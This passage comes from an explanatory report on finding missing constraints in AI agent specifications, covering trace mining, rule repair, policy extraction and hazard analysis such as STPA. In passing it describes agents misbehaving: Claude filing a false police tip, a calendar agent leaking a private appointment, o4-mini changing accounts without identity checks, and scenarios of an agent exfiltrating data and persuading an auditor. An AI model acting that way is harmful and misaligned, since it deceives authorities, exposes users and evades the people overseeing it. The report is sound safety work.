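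| The assistant overwrites the customer's record with blanks | No |
| The email promises the customer a refund | No |
| The assistant sends the email 50 times | No |

Each "no" is a possible gap. A person has to review them, because many changes, such as a different greeting, shouldn't trigger any rule. Choosing changes from the inventory of effects would reduce the number of pointless ones. This test is also weaker than model checking, because a model checker examines every run of its model, while altered traces only resemble things the assistant has already done.

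A firm can also alter tools, and one published experiment does something similar. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) describe a system that uses logical rules to decide which tools an agent may have and when it may use them. They tested it on eight benign tools and eight malicious ones, made by adding hidden behavior to real tools without changing their descriptions. One malicious tool converts PDF files as advertised but also sends them to an outside server.

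| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Descriptions, system calls and effects seen in trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All of these and the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The rules could not distinguish the two groups using only the descriptions. A rule can respond to a change only if its inputs include that change, so a firm that runs this kind of test and gets no response should check the rule's inputs before writing another rule.

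Ravindran and Deochake also altered the rules themselves. Their full set of rules correctly judged all 20 scenarios in which an agent uses tools. They then took a version of the rules written as ordinary program code and removed the part about combinations of actions, such as reading private records and then posting to an outside service. This version still judged all 12 single-step scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

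Deleting rules like this mainly tests the scenarios. If the results stay the same without a certain rule, no scenario depends on it, and its failure would go unnoticed. The experiment cannot reveal rules the researchers never wrote. They also point out that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, which makes a perfect score much less impressive. They describe the rules as an executable specification, "not as a proof that the policy is complete", and recommend mutation tests, checks of which rules the scenarios use, and scenarios written by other people.

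### Hazards missing from both the model and the properties

The email workflow's four properties give it 100 percent coverage against skipped steps. But all four would still hold if the assistant drafted a false safety certificate, a busy manager confirmed it, and the assistant sent it to the building inspectorate and logged it. No mutation could expose this problem, because mutations only change what is in the model, and the model contains the four steps but not the email's recipients or text.

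If someone adds the recipient to the model, a mutation that changes it will show that no property restricts where emails go. These metrics can find modeled behavior that no property restricts, but not a hazard missing from both the model and the properties, just as a check on a rule table cannot find a condition missing from the table.

The model and the properties are likely to omit the same things. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues note that the designer often writes the specification, so behavior missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too. The firm could reduce this overlap by having one person build the model and another write the properties.

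## Learning rules from recorded behavior and written policies

Traces can reveal actions missing from both a model and its properties, because they record what an agent or a person did, whether or not anyone anticipated it. Specification mining turns these records into candidate rules, which a person can accept, correct or reject.

### Protocols learned from traces

In 2002, Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications*, introduced this approach for ordinary programs. They wanted to learn the order in which programs should call the functions of a software library, such as opening a network connection before reading from it and closing it afterwards. They assumed that programs already in use are mostly correct, so common behavior is usually correct behavior. Their system works in four steps:

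1. A tracer records each call to the library, with its arguments and results.
2. The system links calls that share a value. If one call opens connection 7 and a later call reads from connection 7, the two belong together. An expert first has to specify which arguments can carry such links.
3. The system cuts the trace into short scenarios of linked calls and replaces particular values with standard names, so that work on connection 7 looks the same as work on connection 10.
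4. A learning algorithm builds an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, in which each arrow stands for a call. It starts with a tree of all the scenarios and merges states that tend to lead to the same short sequences of calls. Another program then removes the arrows that scenarios are unlikely to use.

Merging lets the automaton generalize. If the traces contain programs that read from a connection once, twice or five times, the automaton will probably allow any number of reads. Removing rare arrows keeps occasional bugs out of the learned rule, but it could harm an agent's specification, because some consequential actions are rare but legitimate. For example, a miner might discard the one trace in which the heating firm's assistant reported a gas leak.

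Ammons and colleagues tested the system on programs that use the copy-and-paste mechanism of X11, which displays windows on Unix computers. The manual requires a program claiming the current selection to pass on the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that prompted the claim. The miner could not find this rule when it learned from all the programs at once, because several of them broke it. The researchers therefore started with one trace that looked correct and added others one at a time, while an expert examined each trace that did not fit the automaton learned so far.

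The final automaton had six states and nine arrows, and it closely matched the manual. Five of the 16 programs violated the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three were harmless because they used the mechanism for their own messages, not for copying and pasting. The researchers concluded that the manual should have made clear that its rule does not apply to every use. Comparing the manual with real behavior exposed this scope error, though the expert still had to inspect 12 of the 16 traces.

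### Invariants in the assistant's emails

A mined rule can also concern values instead of the order of calls. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that looks for invariants, properties that always hold at a certain point in a program, such as a variable being constant, never being zero or staying within a range. Daikon starts with many candidates and drops any that a trace contradicts.

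Suppose the heating firm treats every use of send_email as such a point and records three details:

| Email | Number of recipients | Is the recipient a customer? | Discount offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0% |

The second email eliminates "the discount is zero", and the third eliminates "the recipient is a customer". The remaining candidates are "there is exactly one recipient" and "the discount is between 0 and 5 percent". The one about recipients is probably a coincidence. The one about discounts may surprise the manager, since the assistant has been offering discounts and none of the firm's four rules mentions them. Daikon could find this only because somebody chose to record the discount.

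Three emails are far too few for a reliable rule, but larger samples can produce false rules too. Gabel and Su, in *Testing Mined Specifications*, point out that generalizing from observations is unsound and that mining tools commonly infer false specifications. A firm should therefore ask the manager about each mined rule rather than enforce it automatically.

### Comparing habits with written rules

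The manager can put the mined patterns next to the written rules and look for differences:

| Pattern in the traces | Written rule | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks before every deletion | It must ask before deleting a customer record | The rule and the behavior agree |
| The assistant offers discounts of up to 5 percent | None | The firm is missing a rule about discounts |
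| The assistant emails customers their own service records | It must not email customer data to outsiders | The assistant is breaking the rule, or the rule is too broad |
| The assistant never contacts a public authority | None | The traces do not settle whether it may |

The comparison probably works best with traces of experienced staff, because their habits often follow rules that nobody wrote down. If clerks always phone an elderly customer before canceling a repair visit in January, the firm may want the assistant to do the same. Traces of the assistant show only what it does, and a pattern in them may be a bad habit.

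### "Never done" and "forbidden"

The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. The assistant may never have contacted a public authority because it shouldn't, or because no task called for it, and traces of good behavior look the same in both cases.

Collecting more traces does not solve this in general, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. As Ammons and colleagues explain, the theorem concerns a learner that sees examples of permitted behavior one at a time and guesses the complete rule after each one. Every permitted behavior eventually appears, and no forbidden one ever does. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no single learner can succeed for every regular language, meaning every set of sequences that a finite automaton can describe.

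The idea of the proof applies easily to the office assistant. Suppose the firm has a rule about how many reminders the assistant may send a late payer. The rule could be "at most one", "at most two" and so on, or "any number".

1. The learner sees only cases with one reminder until it guesses "at most one". It has to guess this eventually, because it could be the true rule.
2. Cases with two reminders then appear until the learner guesses "at most two".
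3. This continues forever. Every number of reminders eventually appears, so the true rule is "any number", but the learner keeps changing its guess.

A learner that generalizes more readily might infer "any number" after seeing two reminders. If the true rule is "at most two", no later example will correct the error.

A learner therefore needs other information. Ammons and colleagues used the frequency of each behavior, assuming that incorrect behavior is rare. But earlier researchers had shown that no efficient algorithm can always learn a close approximation of these frequencies, so the team used an algorithm that works well in practice but has no guarantee.

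Instead of learning the exact rule, a firm could make the assistant ask before taking any type of action missing from the traces. The number of questions would depend on how often new types turn up, which is a separate statistical problem. When a manager refuses a request, the firm also gets a labeled example of a forbidden action, which the traces lack.

### Constraints that explain what people avoid

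Inverse constraint learning combines recorded behavior with information about what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. If people keep avoiding an action that would have helped them, they are probably following a constraint.

The usual version assumes that people choose good options more often than bad ones. The probability of each permitted course of action is proportional to eʳ, where r is its reward. Let p be the probability that a person would take a certain course of action in one case if nothing forbade it. If it never appears in n cases, assuming a ban makes the record more likely by a factor of

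1 ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ

The method adds the constraint that raises the likelihood most and repeats this until further constraints make little difference.

The method can distinguish between two actions even when neither appears in the traces. Suppose a clerk at the heating firm has to clear a list of complaints. Closing a complaint without replying is fastest, so a clerk with no constraints would do it 70 percent of the time. Writing a letter is so slow that the clerk would choose it only 1 percent of the time. In 20 recorded cases, the clerk did neither. A ban on closing complaints without a reply would make that absence 1 ÷ 0.3²⁰, or about 29 billion, times more likely, so a ban is a very good explanation. A ban on letters would make their absence only 1 ÷ 0.99²⁰, or about 1.2, times more likely, so the missing letters are almost no evidence of a ban.

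This result depends on the accuracy of the assumed reward. A clerk who enjoys talking to customers might answer every complaint without any rule requiring it. If the assumed reward omits that enjoyment, the method would wrongly infer a ban on ignoring complaints.

Inverse constraint learning also reveals little about actions that nobody has a reason to take. Suppose a clerk with no constraints would make a false statement to the police in one case out of 10,000. Observing 1,000 cases without a false statement raises the odds that the clerk is constrained from making one by a factor of only about 1.1. The method is therefore most useful for the omissions covered by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where ignoring something people value helps with the task.

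### Repairing rules with labeled failures

Labels provide the missing information more directly. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, use traces that people have labeled safe or unsafe to improve rules that experts have already written. The rules are in AgentSpec, the language in which unmentioned actions go ahead. Each rule combines predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "this command destroys data" or "the robot is carrying liquid". The program has a fixed library of 16 to 24 predicates for each domain and repeats four steps:

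1. It runs the current rules on the labeled traces and collects the mistakes, which are unsafe traces the rules missed and safe traces they flagged.
2. It uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a simple logical formula that fits one set of examples but not another. Here the formula should hold for the missed unsafe traces and not for the wrongly flagged safe ones.
3. It uses the predicates in that formula to propose edits. An edit can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
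4. It tests the candidates on the labeled traces and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise it stops.

In one example, the original rule flags every network call. This wrongly flags package managers, which download software, so the program adds an exception for them. It then finds that the rule missed a script that stole passwords by starting a second program to make the network call, so it adds a rule for code that reads credentials and contacts an outside computer.

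The team tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running code and 100 traces of simulated household robots. Of the code traces, 91 were unsafe and came from an existing benchmark with 25 categories of risk. A language model generated the 100 safe ones to resemble the unsafe ones without the danger. Of the robot traces, 52 were unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag:

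| Domain | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.4% | 96.0% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Household robots | 100% | 92.5% | 32.7% | 94.2% |

The experts' code rules were too broad and their robot rules were too narrow, and the edits corrected both. But these figures may overstate how well the method works. Ma and colleagues say the results come from traces that were not used for learning, but the robot figures account for all 52 unsafe traces in the collection. The code results before and after the edits also imply different numbers of unsafe traces.

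A separate transfer test gives cleaner evidence. The program learned rules from a random 70 percent of the traces, and the team tested them on the other 30 percent. The rules had 100 percent precision and 91.7 percent recall for code, and 80.0 percent precision and 88.9 percent recall for robots. They missed about one in 12 unsafe code traces and one in nine unsafe robot traces.

Because the split was random, most kinds of danger probably appeared in both parts, so the test shows only that the rules can detect new instances of familiar dangers. A program can learn from labeled failures only about failures that somebody has already seen, and rules distilled from a benchmark have the same limit. No collection of labeled traces from before July 2026 would have contained the false police tip unless somebody had imagined something like it.

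The fixed library is another limit, but Ma and colleagues point out that the mistakes left over at the end show where it needs a new predicate. Suppose the heating firm labels a booking form safe and a form containing a false tip unsafe, and its only predicates are "destructive" and "external". Both forms are external and not destructive, so no combination of these predicates can separate them. The resulting mistake reveals that a condition is missing, which a completeness check on a table of rules cannot do. A person still has to work out what the condition is.

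People also have to review the edited rules, which seems manageable. Ten practitioners rated the rules' decisions 4.97 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, compared with 3.45 for the decisions of a language model that classified traces directly.

### Rules extracted from prompts

Many firms already have written instructions for their agents, which contain explicit prohibitions that traces lack. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, which uses a language model to turn an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions into separate, checkable rules. It extracts four types:

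| Type of rule | What it restricts | Example for an airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the agent tells the user | It must not give subjective recommendations |
| Transition | The order or combination of steps | It must not call a tool and reply to the user in the same message |
| Forbidden edge | Which tool may follow another | It must not go from issuing a certificate to canceling a reservation |
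| Argument | The values a tool accepts | A payment method must be in the customer's profile |

For each task, AgentPex also predicts a suitable sequence of tool calls and the result they should produce. A language model then compares the agent's trace with the rules and predictions.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 traces from a benchmark of customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of three older models in the test, got a perfect outcome score in 58 traces, but AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. By far the most common violation was replying to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often does no harm. Seven times, o4-mini committed a more serious violation by changing an account without first doing a required identity check.

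These are all rule violations. For coverage, the extracted list is more useful than the scores because the manager can compare it with the inventory of effects to look for any that no rule mentions.

This comparison works better because AgentPex excludes rules that are only implied. It prompts the language model to extract only what the text directly states, and to return an empty list if it finds nothing. If the model added sensible rules of its own, it would hide the gaps the manager is looking for. But the resulting list is narrower than what a reasonable reader would understand from the text. For example, most clerks would take "do not buy anything" to rule out a free trial that turns into a paid subscription, whereas AgentPex would presumably list only the ban on buying.

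The researchers checked small samples of the extracted rules by hand against the phone company's instructions. Of ten passages in the instructions, the model had captured nine and missed one that was only about formatting. Of ten extracted rules, nine were faithful to the text, and one had a scope error because it omitted a condition that limited when it applied.

Capturing nine out of ten passages means the extractor covers most of the policy's text, not most of the agent's actions. Even a perfect extractor would turn the heating firm's four rules into four checkable rules and produce no rule about statements to the building inspectorate. The extracted rules omit whatever the policy omits, so the manager still needs to compare them with the tool list or the traces.

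### Use on agents so far

Researchers have done little of this with AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents built on language models. Only eight focus on specification, compared with 15 on verification, and none is about inverse constraint learning. The survey calls automated mining of specifications from demonstrations or regulatory documents "nascent" and lists mining them from labeled traces as a direction for future research. Its main search ended on May 29, 2026, shortly before AutoSpec appeared, and a later check found ten relevant earlier studies it had missed.

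One of the 38 studies describes ProbGuard, which learns from past traces to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one state to another, and warns when a violation becomes likely. In driving scenarios it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and with household agents it reduced unsafe behavior by about 65 percent. Somebody has to define the violations first, so ProbGuard predicts when an agent will break a known rule but does not find missing rules.

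To have a program check its policy exactly, a firm needs the policy in formal logic, and the survey also shows that language models can make many errors when translating ordinary language into that form. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output had valid syntax in 96.1 percent of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 percent. Newer models probably do better.

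Dantas and colleagues cite another study, of translating requirements into temporal logic, which describes the order of events. Accuracy was 44.4 percent when the model worked alone and 86.1 percent when users could clear up ambiguities. A manager who uses an extractor should therefore compare each formal rule with the sentence it came from. That would take a few minutes for the heating firm's four rules and far longer for the airline's instructions, from which AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules.

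## Finding missing constraints by hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from the harm people want to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause it. It can therefore find types of action that an extractor misses because no rule in the policy mentions them and a miner misses because they appear in no past trace. For example, the heating firm's assistant has never written to the building inspectorate, and none of its four rules mentions doing so. But a manager who starts from "a tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning" and asks how the assistant could contribute will probably think of a false safety certificate.

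### The four steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who checked the requirements for TCAS II, has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. Engineers use it in aviation, car-making, rail and defense. It assumes that parts can cause an accident together even when each works as designed. When Claude sent the false police tip, for example, the browser and the web form both worked as designed.

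The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the analysis into four steps, which Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarize. At the heating firm, they might go like this:

1. The analyst lists losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For the loss "a tenant is poisoned", one hazard is "an unsafe boiler stays in use", since a closed window may be enough to do the rest. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: an unsafe boiler must not stay in use.
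2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram showing who directs whom and what information comes back. The manager instructs the assistant, the assistant books engineers and writes to customers and authorities, and the engineers send back reports.
3. The analyst takes each control action, meaning a command or other directive in the diagram, and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen: nobody gives the command, somebody gives it wrongly, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or not long enough. The results are called unsafe control actions.
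4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen or why a correct action might have no effect.

For two of the assistant's control actions, the third step could produce this table:

| | Report a boiler's condition to the inspectorate | Tell a customer to turn a boiler off |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An engineer finds a dangerous boiler and the assistant does not report it | A customer describes headaches and a smell of fumes, and the assistant only offers an appointment |
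| Given wrongly | The assistant reports that a failed boiler has passed | The assistant tells an elderly customer with a sound boiler to turn it off in freezing weather |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant reports a pass before the engineer has visited | The warning goes out the next morning |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, since a report is a single act | The assistant withdraws the warning before the repair is finished |

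The right-hand column is advice in a chat window, which an inventory of tools would miss.

The top row is especially useful because the missing rule there is a duty, while most other methods look for things an agent should not do. Having the agent refuse unreviewed actions by default would not supply that duty.

The fourth step often shows that a rule alone is not enough. The assistant might report a failed boiler as passed because it read last year's report, because the manager told it to file every overdue certificate by Friday, or because the engineers' form has "passed" ticked in advance. A rule requiring a report from the current visit would stop the assistant from relying on the old one, but somebody would still have to redesign the form.

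The analysis depends on its list of losses. An analyst who thinks only of the firm and its customers will not list wasted police time, and the later steps will not add it. Anthropic might have foreseen the false tip if it had listed the people behind the webpages among those who could lose something, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

### HAZOP and FMEA

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from what each part of a design is meant to do. A team applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" could mean a blockage and "reverse" could mean coolant flowing backwards. For the intention "the assistant emails a quotation to the customer", "no" means the quotation is never sent, "more" means it goes to the whole mailing list, and "other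 than" means it goes to a different customer. The guide words work well for finding scope errors because they vary the target and extent of a known action. They are less useful for finding an action that nobody intended, such as writing to the police, because there is no intention to vary.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail and what would follow. It is very popular in some fields, such as radiation therapy, where 48 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used it. For the office assistant, it would readily find that the mail server could go down or that update_record could stop halfway. It is less likely to find the false certificate, because the assistant can send one while every component is working. Teams usually rank the failures by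 scoring severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores, but Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that multiplying them makes no mathematical sense because they are only rankings. For example, failures scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both come to 192, but raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 and the second to only 216.

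### A private appointment in a rescheduling email

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent's three tools list events with their details, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works as intended.

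The analysis begins with the people affected, the user and the event's other attendees, and defines losses based on what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is late notice of a change. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from these losses. Notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event and nothing private, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorizes it. The agent must also promptly tell all the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

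The specification needs both requirements. Someone worried only about privacy could have stopped the agent from sending email, and Bob would then have arrived at noon for a meeting that had moved to three.

A program cannot check words like "private" and "promptly" as they stand, so the researchers rewrite the requirements as formal rules:

| Requirement | Formal rule | What the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
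| Emails reveal nothing private | The details of an event, and anything derived from them, are private from people who do not attend it, and no email may give its recipient such data | Where information can flow |
| Attendees hear of changes promptly | Directly after each change to an event, the agent sends one email to every attendee | The order of tool calls |

Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some calls, requiring others, allowing safe ones, and asking the user about the rest. Choosing how strict to make the rules is hard. The researchers mention the conservative option of blocking all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent presumably has to list the events to find a clash, so this option would also seem to block the emails that the other rule requires.

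To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues described the tools, messages and privacy labels in Alloy, a modeling language with a program that searches every run up to a limited length. Without the rules, the program quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps, it found none. It still found useful runs, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, so the rules did not pass the test simply by stopping all email.

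The search covers only runs within the length limit, so it could miss a leak that needs a longer run. It also takes the labels as given. In a working system, something has to mark the appointment as private, and the researchers propose requiring MCP servers to supply such labels. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

A more important limit for coverage is that Alloy checks only the hazards someone has put in its model. Doshi and colleagues note that the agent might also move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but neither rule prevents this. The agent could move a meeting with the firm's largest customer to midnight and still comply with both rules, as long as it promptly told everyone and gave no private reason.

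### Causes outside the agent

A specification that tells an agent to ask a person relies on that person, and STPA can include people in the control structure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) does this for an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness in its own research. The agent can change code and browse the web, and the control structure includes the developers, an auditor and several monitoring programs.

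Mylius lists six losses for the company and 18 hazards, then follows one loss, the unauthorized loss of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. The published examples include a control action numbered 24, so there are probably at least 24 control actions, which would mean at least 96 questions in the third step. The paper lists 15 unsafe versions of four of these control actions and develops loss scenarios for four of the 15.

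Other researchers had already sketched a safety argument for the same situation, without trying to be exhaustive. Mylius's scenarios make explicit some human and organizational causes that the sketch left implicit. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because of competitive or economic pressure to complete high-priority research, and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to approve something suspicious. The scenarios also include technical causes, such as a reset command that fails when nothing in the design checks whether it worked.

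These causes lie mostly outside the agent's own rules. The heating firm could have a similar problem with its rule that the assistant must ask before deleting a customer record. The rule counts toward coverage because it is a deliberate verdict on that action, but it provides no protection if the manager approves every request without reading it.

Mylius's analysis demonstrates STPA but does not measure how much it adds. One analyst worked from the earlier sketch, and no other team analyzed the same system with a different method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Mylius also cites some evidence from practice, a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

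### How much analysts miss

STPA had a modest advantage in a controlled comparison. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students look for software safety requirements in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each system. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works back from a known accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

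| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Groups using STPA found nearly twice as many requirements as groups using fault trees and took about a third longer. The STPA groups used almost all of the two hours available, so they might have found more with extra time. Fault trees also start from the harm but did worst, which suggests that STPA's advantage comes more from its list of questions about every control action than from its starting point.

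The percentages in the first column add up to 100, which would be a coincidence if the methods had found some of the same requirements. The researchers probably counted a requirement once for each method that found it. The column therefore compares how much each method produced, and does not show that STPA missed 56 percent of the requirements. No column includes requirements that all three methods missed. The types in the second column come partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favor her method.

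Two teams can disagree widely even when they use the same method. In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited teams at two English hospitals to carry out separate FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics. Both teams described the process similarly and listed 50 possible failures each, but only 17 were on both lists. Either team could have thought its list fairly complete before seeing the other's.

The researchers then compared the lists with incidents staff had reported in the three years up to January 2009. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 relevant incidents (59 percent). Of the nine they missed, two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of by injection, and seven were doses that nobody gave. STPA's question about actions "not given" and HAZOP's "no" both cover missed doses, so a checklist might well have caught most of the nine. Reading the hospitals'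 own incident reports would have caught them too. The sample is small and staff do not report everything, so the real share of foreseen incidents could be higher or lower.

Using two methods helps, but less than one might hope. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops on a London service for patients who take blood thinners. One group of five used a healthcare version of FMEA. A matched group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a quicker method that uses guide words, as HAZOP does.

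| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT group fully identified none of these and missed seven entirely, including the risk of recording the wrong dose. Nine of the ten participants thought the process needed more time.

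Potts and colleagues estimated from the overlap between the two groups' findings that the service had about 190 risks. Together, the groups had found roughly 110 of them, a little under 60 percent. The estimate uses a method from wildlife counts and depends on that method's assumptions.

Both groups also missed whole categories of risk. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious problems arose when patients moved between services, for example between the clinic and their family doctor, but these transfers hardly came up in either workshop. Nobody mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. Potts and colleagues blame the task diagram that both groups worked from, which showed only the steps under the clinic's direct control.

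### Hazards outside the task

Task diagrams cause similar trouble for mobile robots. A robot that delivers medicines in a hospital also meets children, wet floors and people asleep in corridors, but a diagram of the delivery task leaves these out because they aren't steps in it. In environmental survey hazard analysis, the analyst looks for such encounters by going through the robot's surroundings instead of its task, asking what the robot could meet there and what could go wrong.

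A similar survey would suit an agent that works on the open web. The heating firm could list who and what its assistant might encounter, such as relatives writing from a customer's account, automatic replies, a supplier's own AI agent, or a journalist asking about an accident. Each entry raises questions that the assistant's job description does not. In Anthropic's test on randomly selected webpages, Claude could encounter almost anything on the web. A survey of the kinds of forms on websites could have identified tip lines, petitions and emergency contacts before Claude came across them.

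The analyst can forget part of the surroundings too, as with any list. But someone who forgot a hazard when thinking about the task may remember it when thinking about the surroundings, so using different starting points seems a better use of time than repeating one analysis.

### How the work grows

Thorough hazard analysis can take a lot of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues estimate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions (four per control action) and 320 loss scenarios (four per unsafe control action). At that rate, the ten consequential action types the heating firm has identified so far would produce 40 unsafe actions and 160 scenarios. At five minutes each, the scenarios alone would take more than 13 hours.

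Many organizations don't find time for hazard analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports on a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, where staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. They dropped seven of the other 11 because participants were too busy.

STPA lets the firm do part of the analysis and still know which part it has done. It links each unsafe action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so the firm can start with actions that could poison tenants and leave those that could lead to lost discounts for later. The firm should not count action types it has not yet analyzed as covered.

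### Language models as analysts

Language models can do much of the writing in a hazard analysis cheaply. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyze a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They deliberately chose an application that seemed harmless, and asked the model to consider those affected only indirectly, such as local businesses and the organizations that look after trails. The analysis produced 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

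Some of the results were valuable. The researchers say they would not have anticipated, for example, that the assistant might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are closer to missing features. With a person supervising, the model merged the 1,159 hazards into 50. The researchers then designed remedies for three of these as illustrations, covering personalization, monitoring and withdrawing consent. A busy firm could easily stop after a few remedies too, and its assistant might still recommend dangerous trails.

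Hong and colleagues warn that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable and that developers may rely on the model too much. A list of 1,159 hazards also looks thorough, which may discourage people from adding to it.

Models make mistakes in this work, and the published accuracy figures need careful interpretation. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of the control actions (78 percent) and 49 of the scenarios (98 percent) to be both correct and useful. Earlier studies with older models found that about half of the output or less was correct.

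But 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, which the researchers had included in the prompt. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The reviewers accepted all 22, so at most 28 of the scenarios were about the aircraft. The aircraft example also comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which the model may have seen in training. Even a perfect score would show only that the listed items were good, and would not show how many were missing.

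Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, try to stop a language model from skipping questions. In their tool, the model first proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a blank entry for each pairing of a control action with one of the four ways it can be unsafe. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies.

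The researchers ran the tool with five models on three systems: a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Both models had to fill every blank entry, so the difference presumably arose mainly in the control structure, where a model that lists fewer control actions gets fewer questions. A table of rules can likewise have a verdict in every cell and still lack a condition.

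Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself, since an analysis that omits a hazard can contribute to an accident. They found that a call to the language model might go unlogged, the model's version might change between runs without anyone noticing, or a report might go out with errors in it. Somebody could also tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis away from a hazard. From these risks they derived eight principles for governing the tool, such as keeping an audit log and treating outside descriptions as untrusted.

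They then had language models run the same kind of analysis on the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight principles, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three. The researchers conclude that model capability is the limiting factor. However, both pairs had the eight principles in their instructions, so the stronger pair's perfect score is weak evidence that it would have found the hazards unaided. In the same test without any principles provided, the weaker pair did better, covering six. A program scored the results by searching for certain wording, which rewards longer answers.

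Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers have yet analyzed the same systems for comparison. The 183 unsafe actions that Claude Sonnet 4 listed may include most of the important ones, or they may repeat a few ideas many times. The heating firm could learn something by having the manager and an engineer each list the losses they can think of before they see the model's list, which is likely to influence their thinking.

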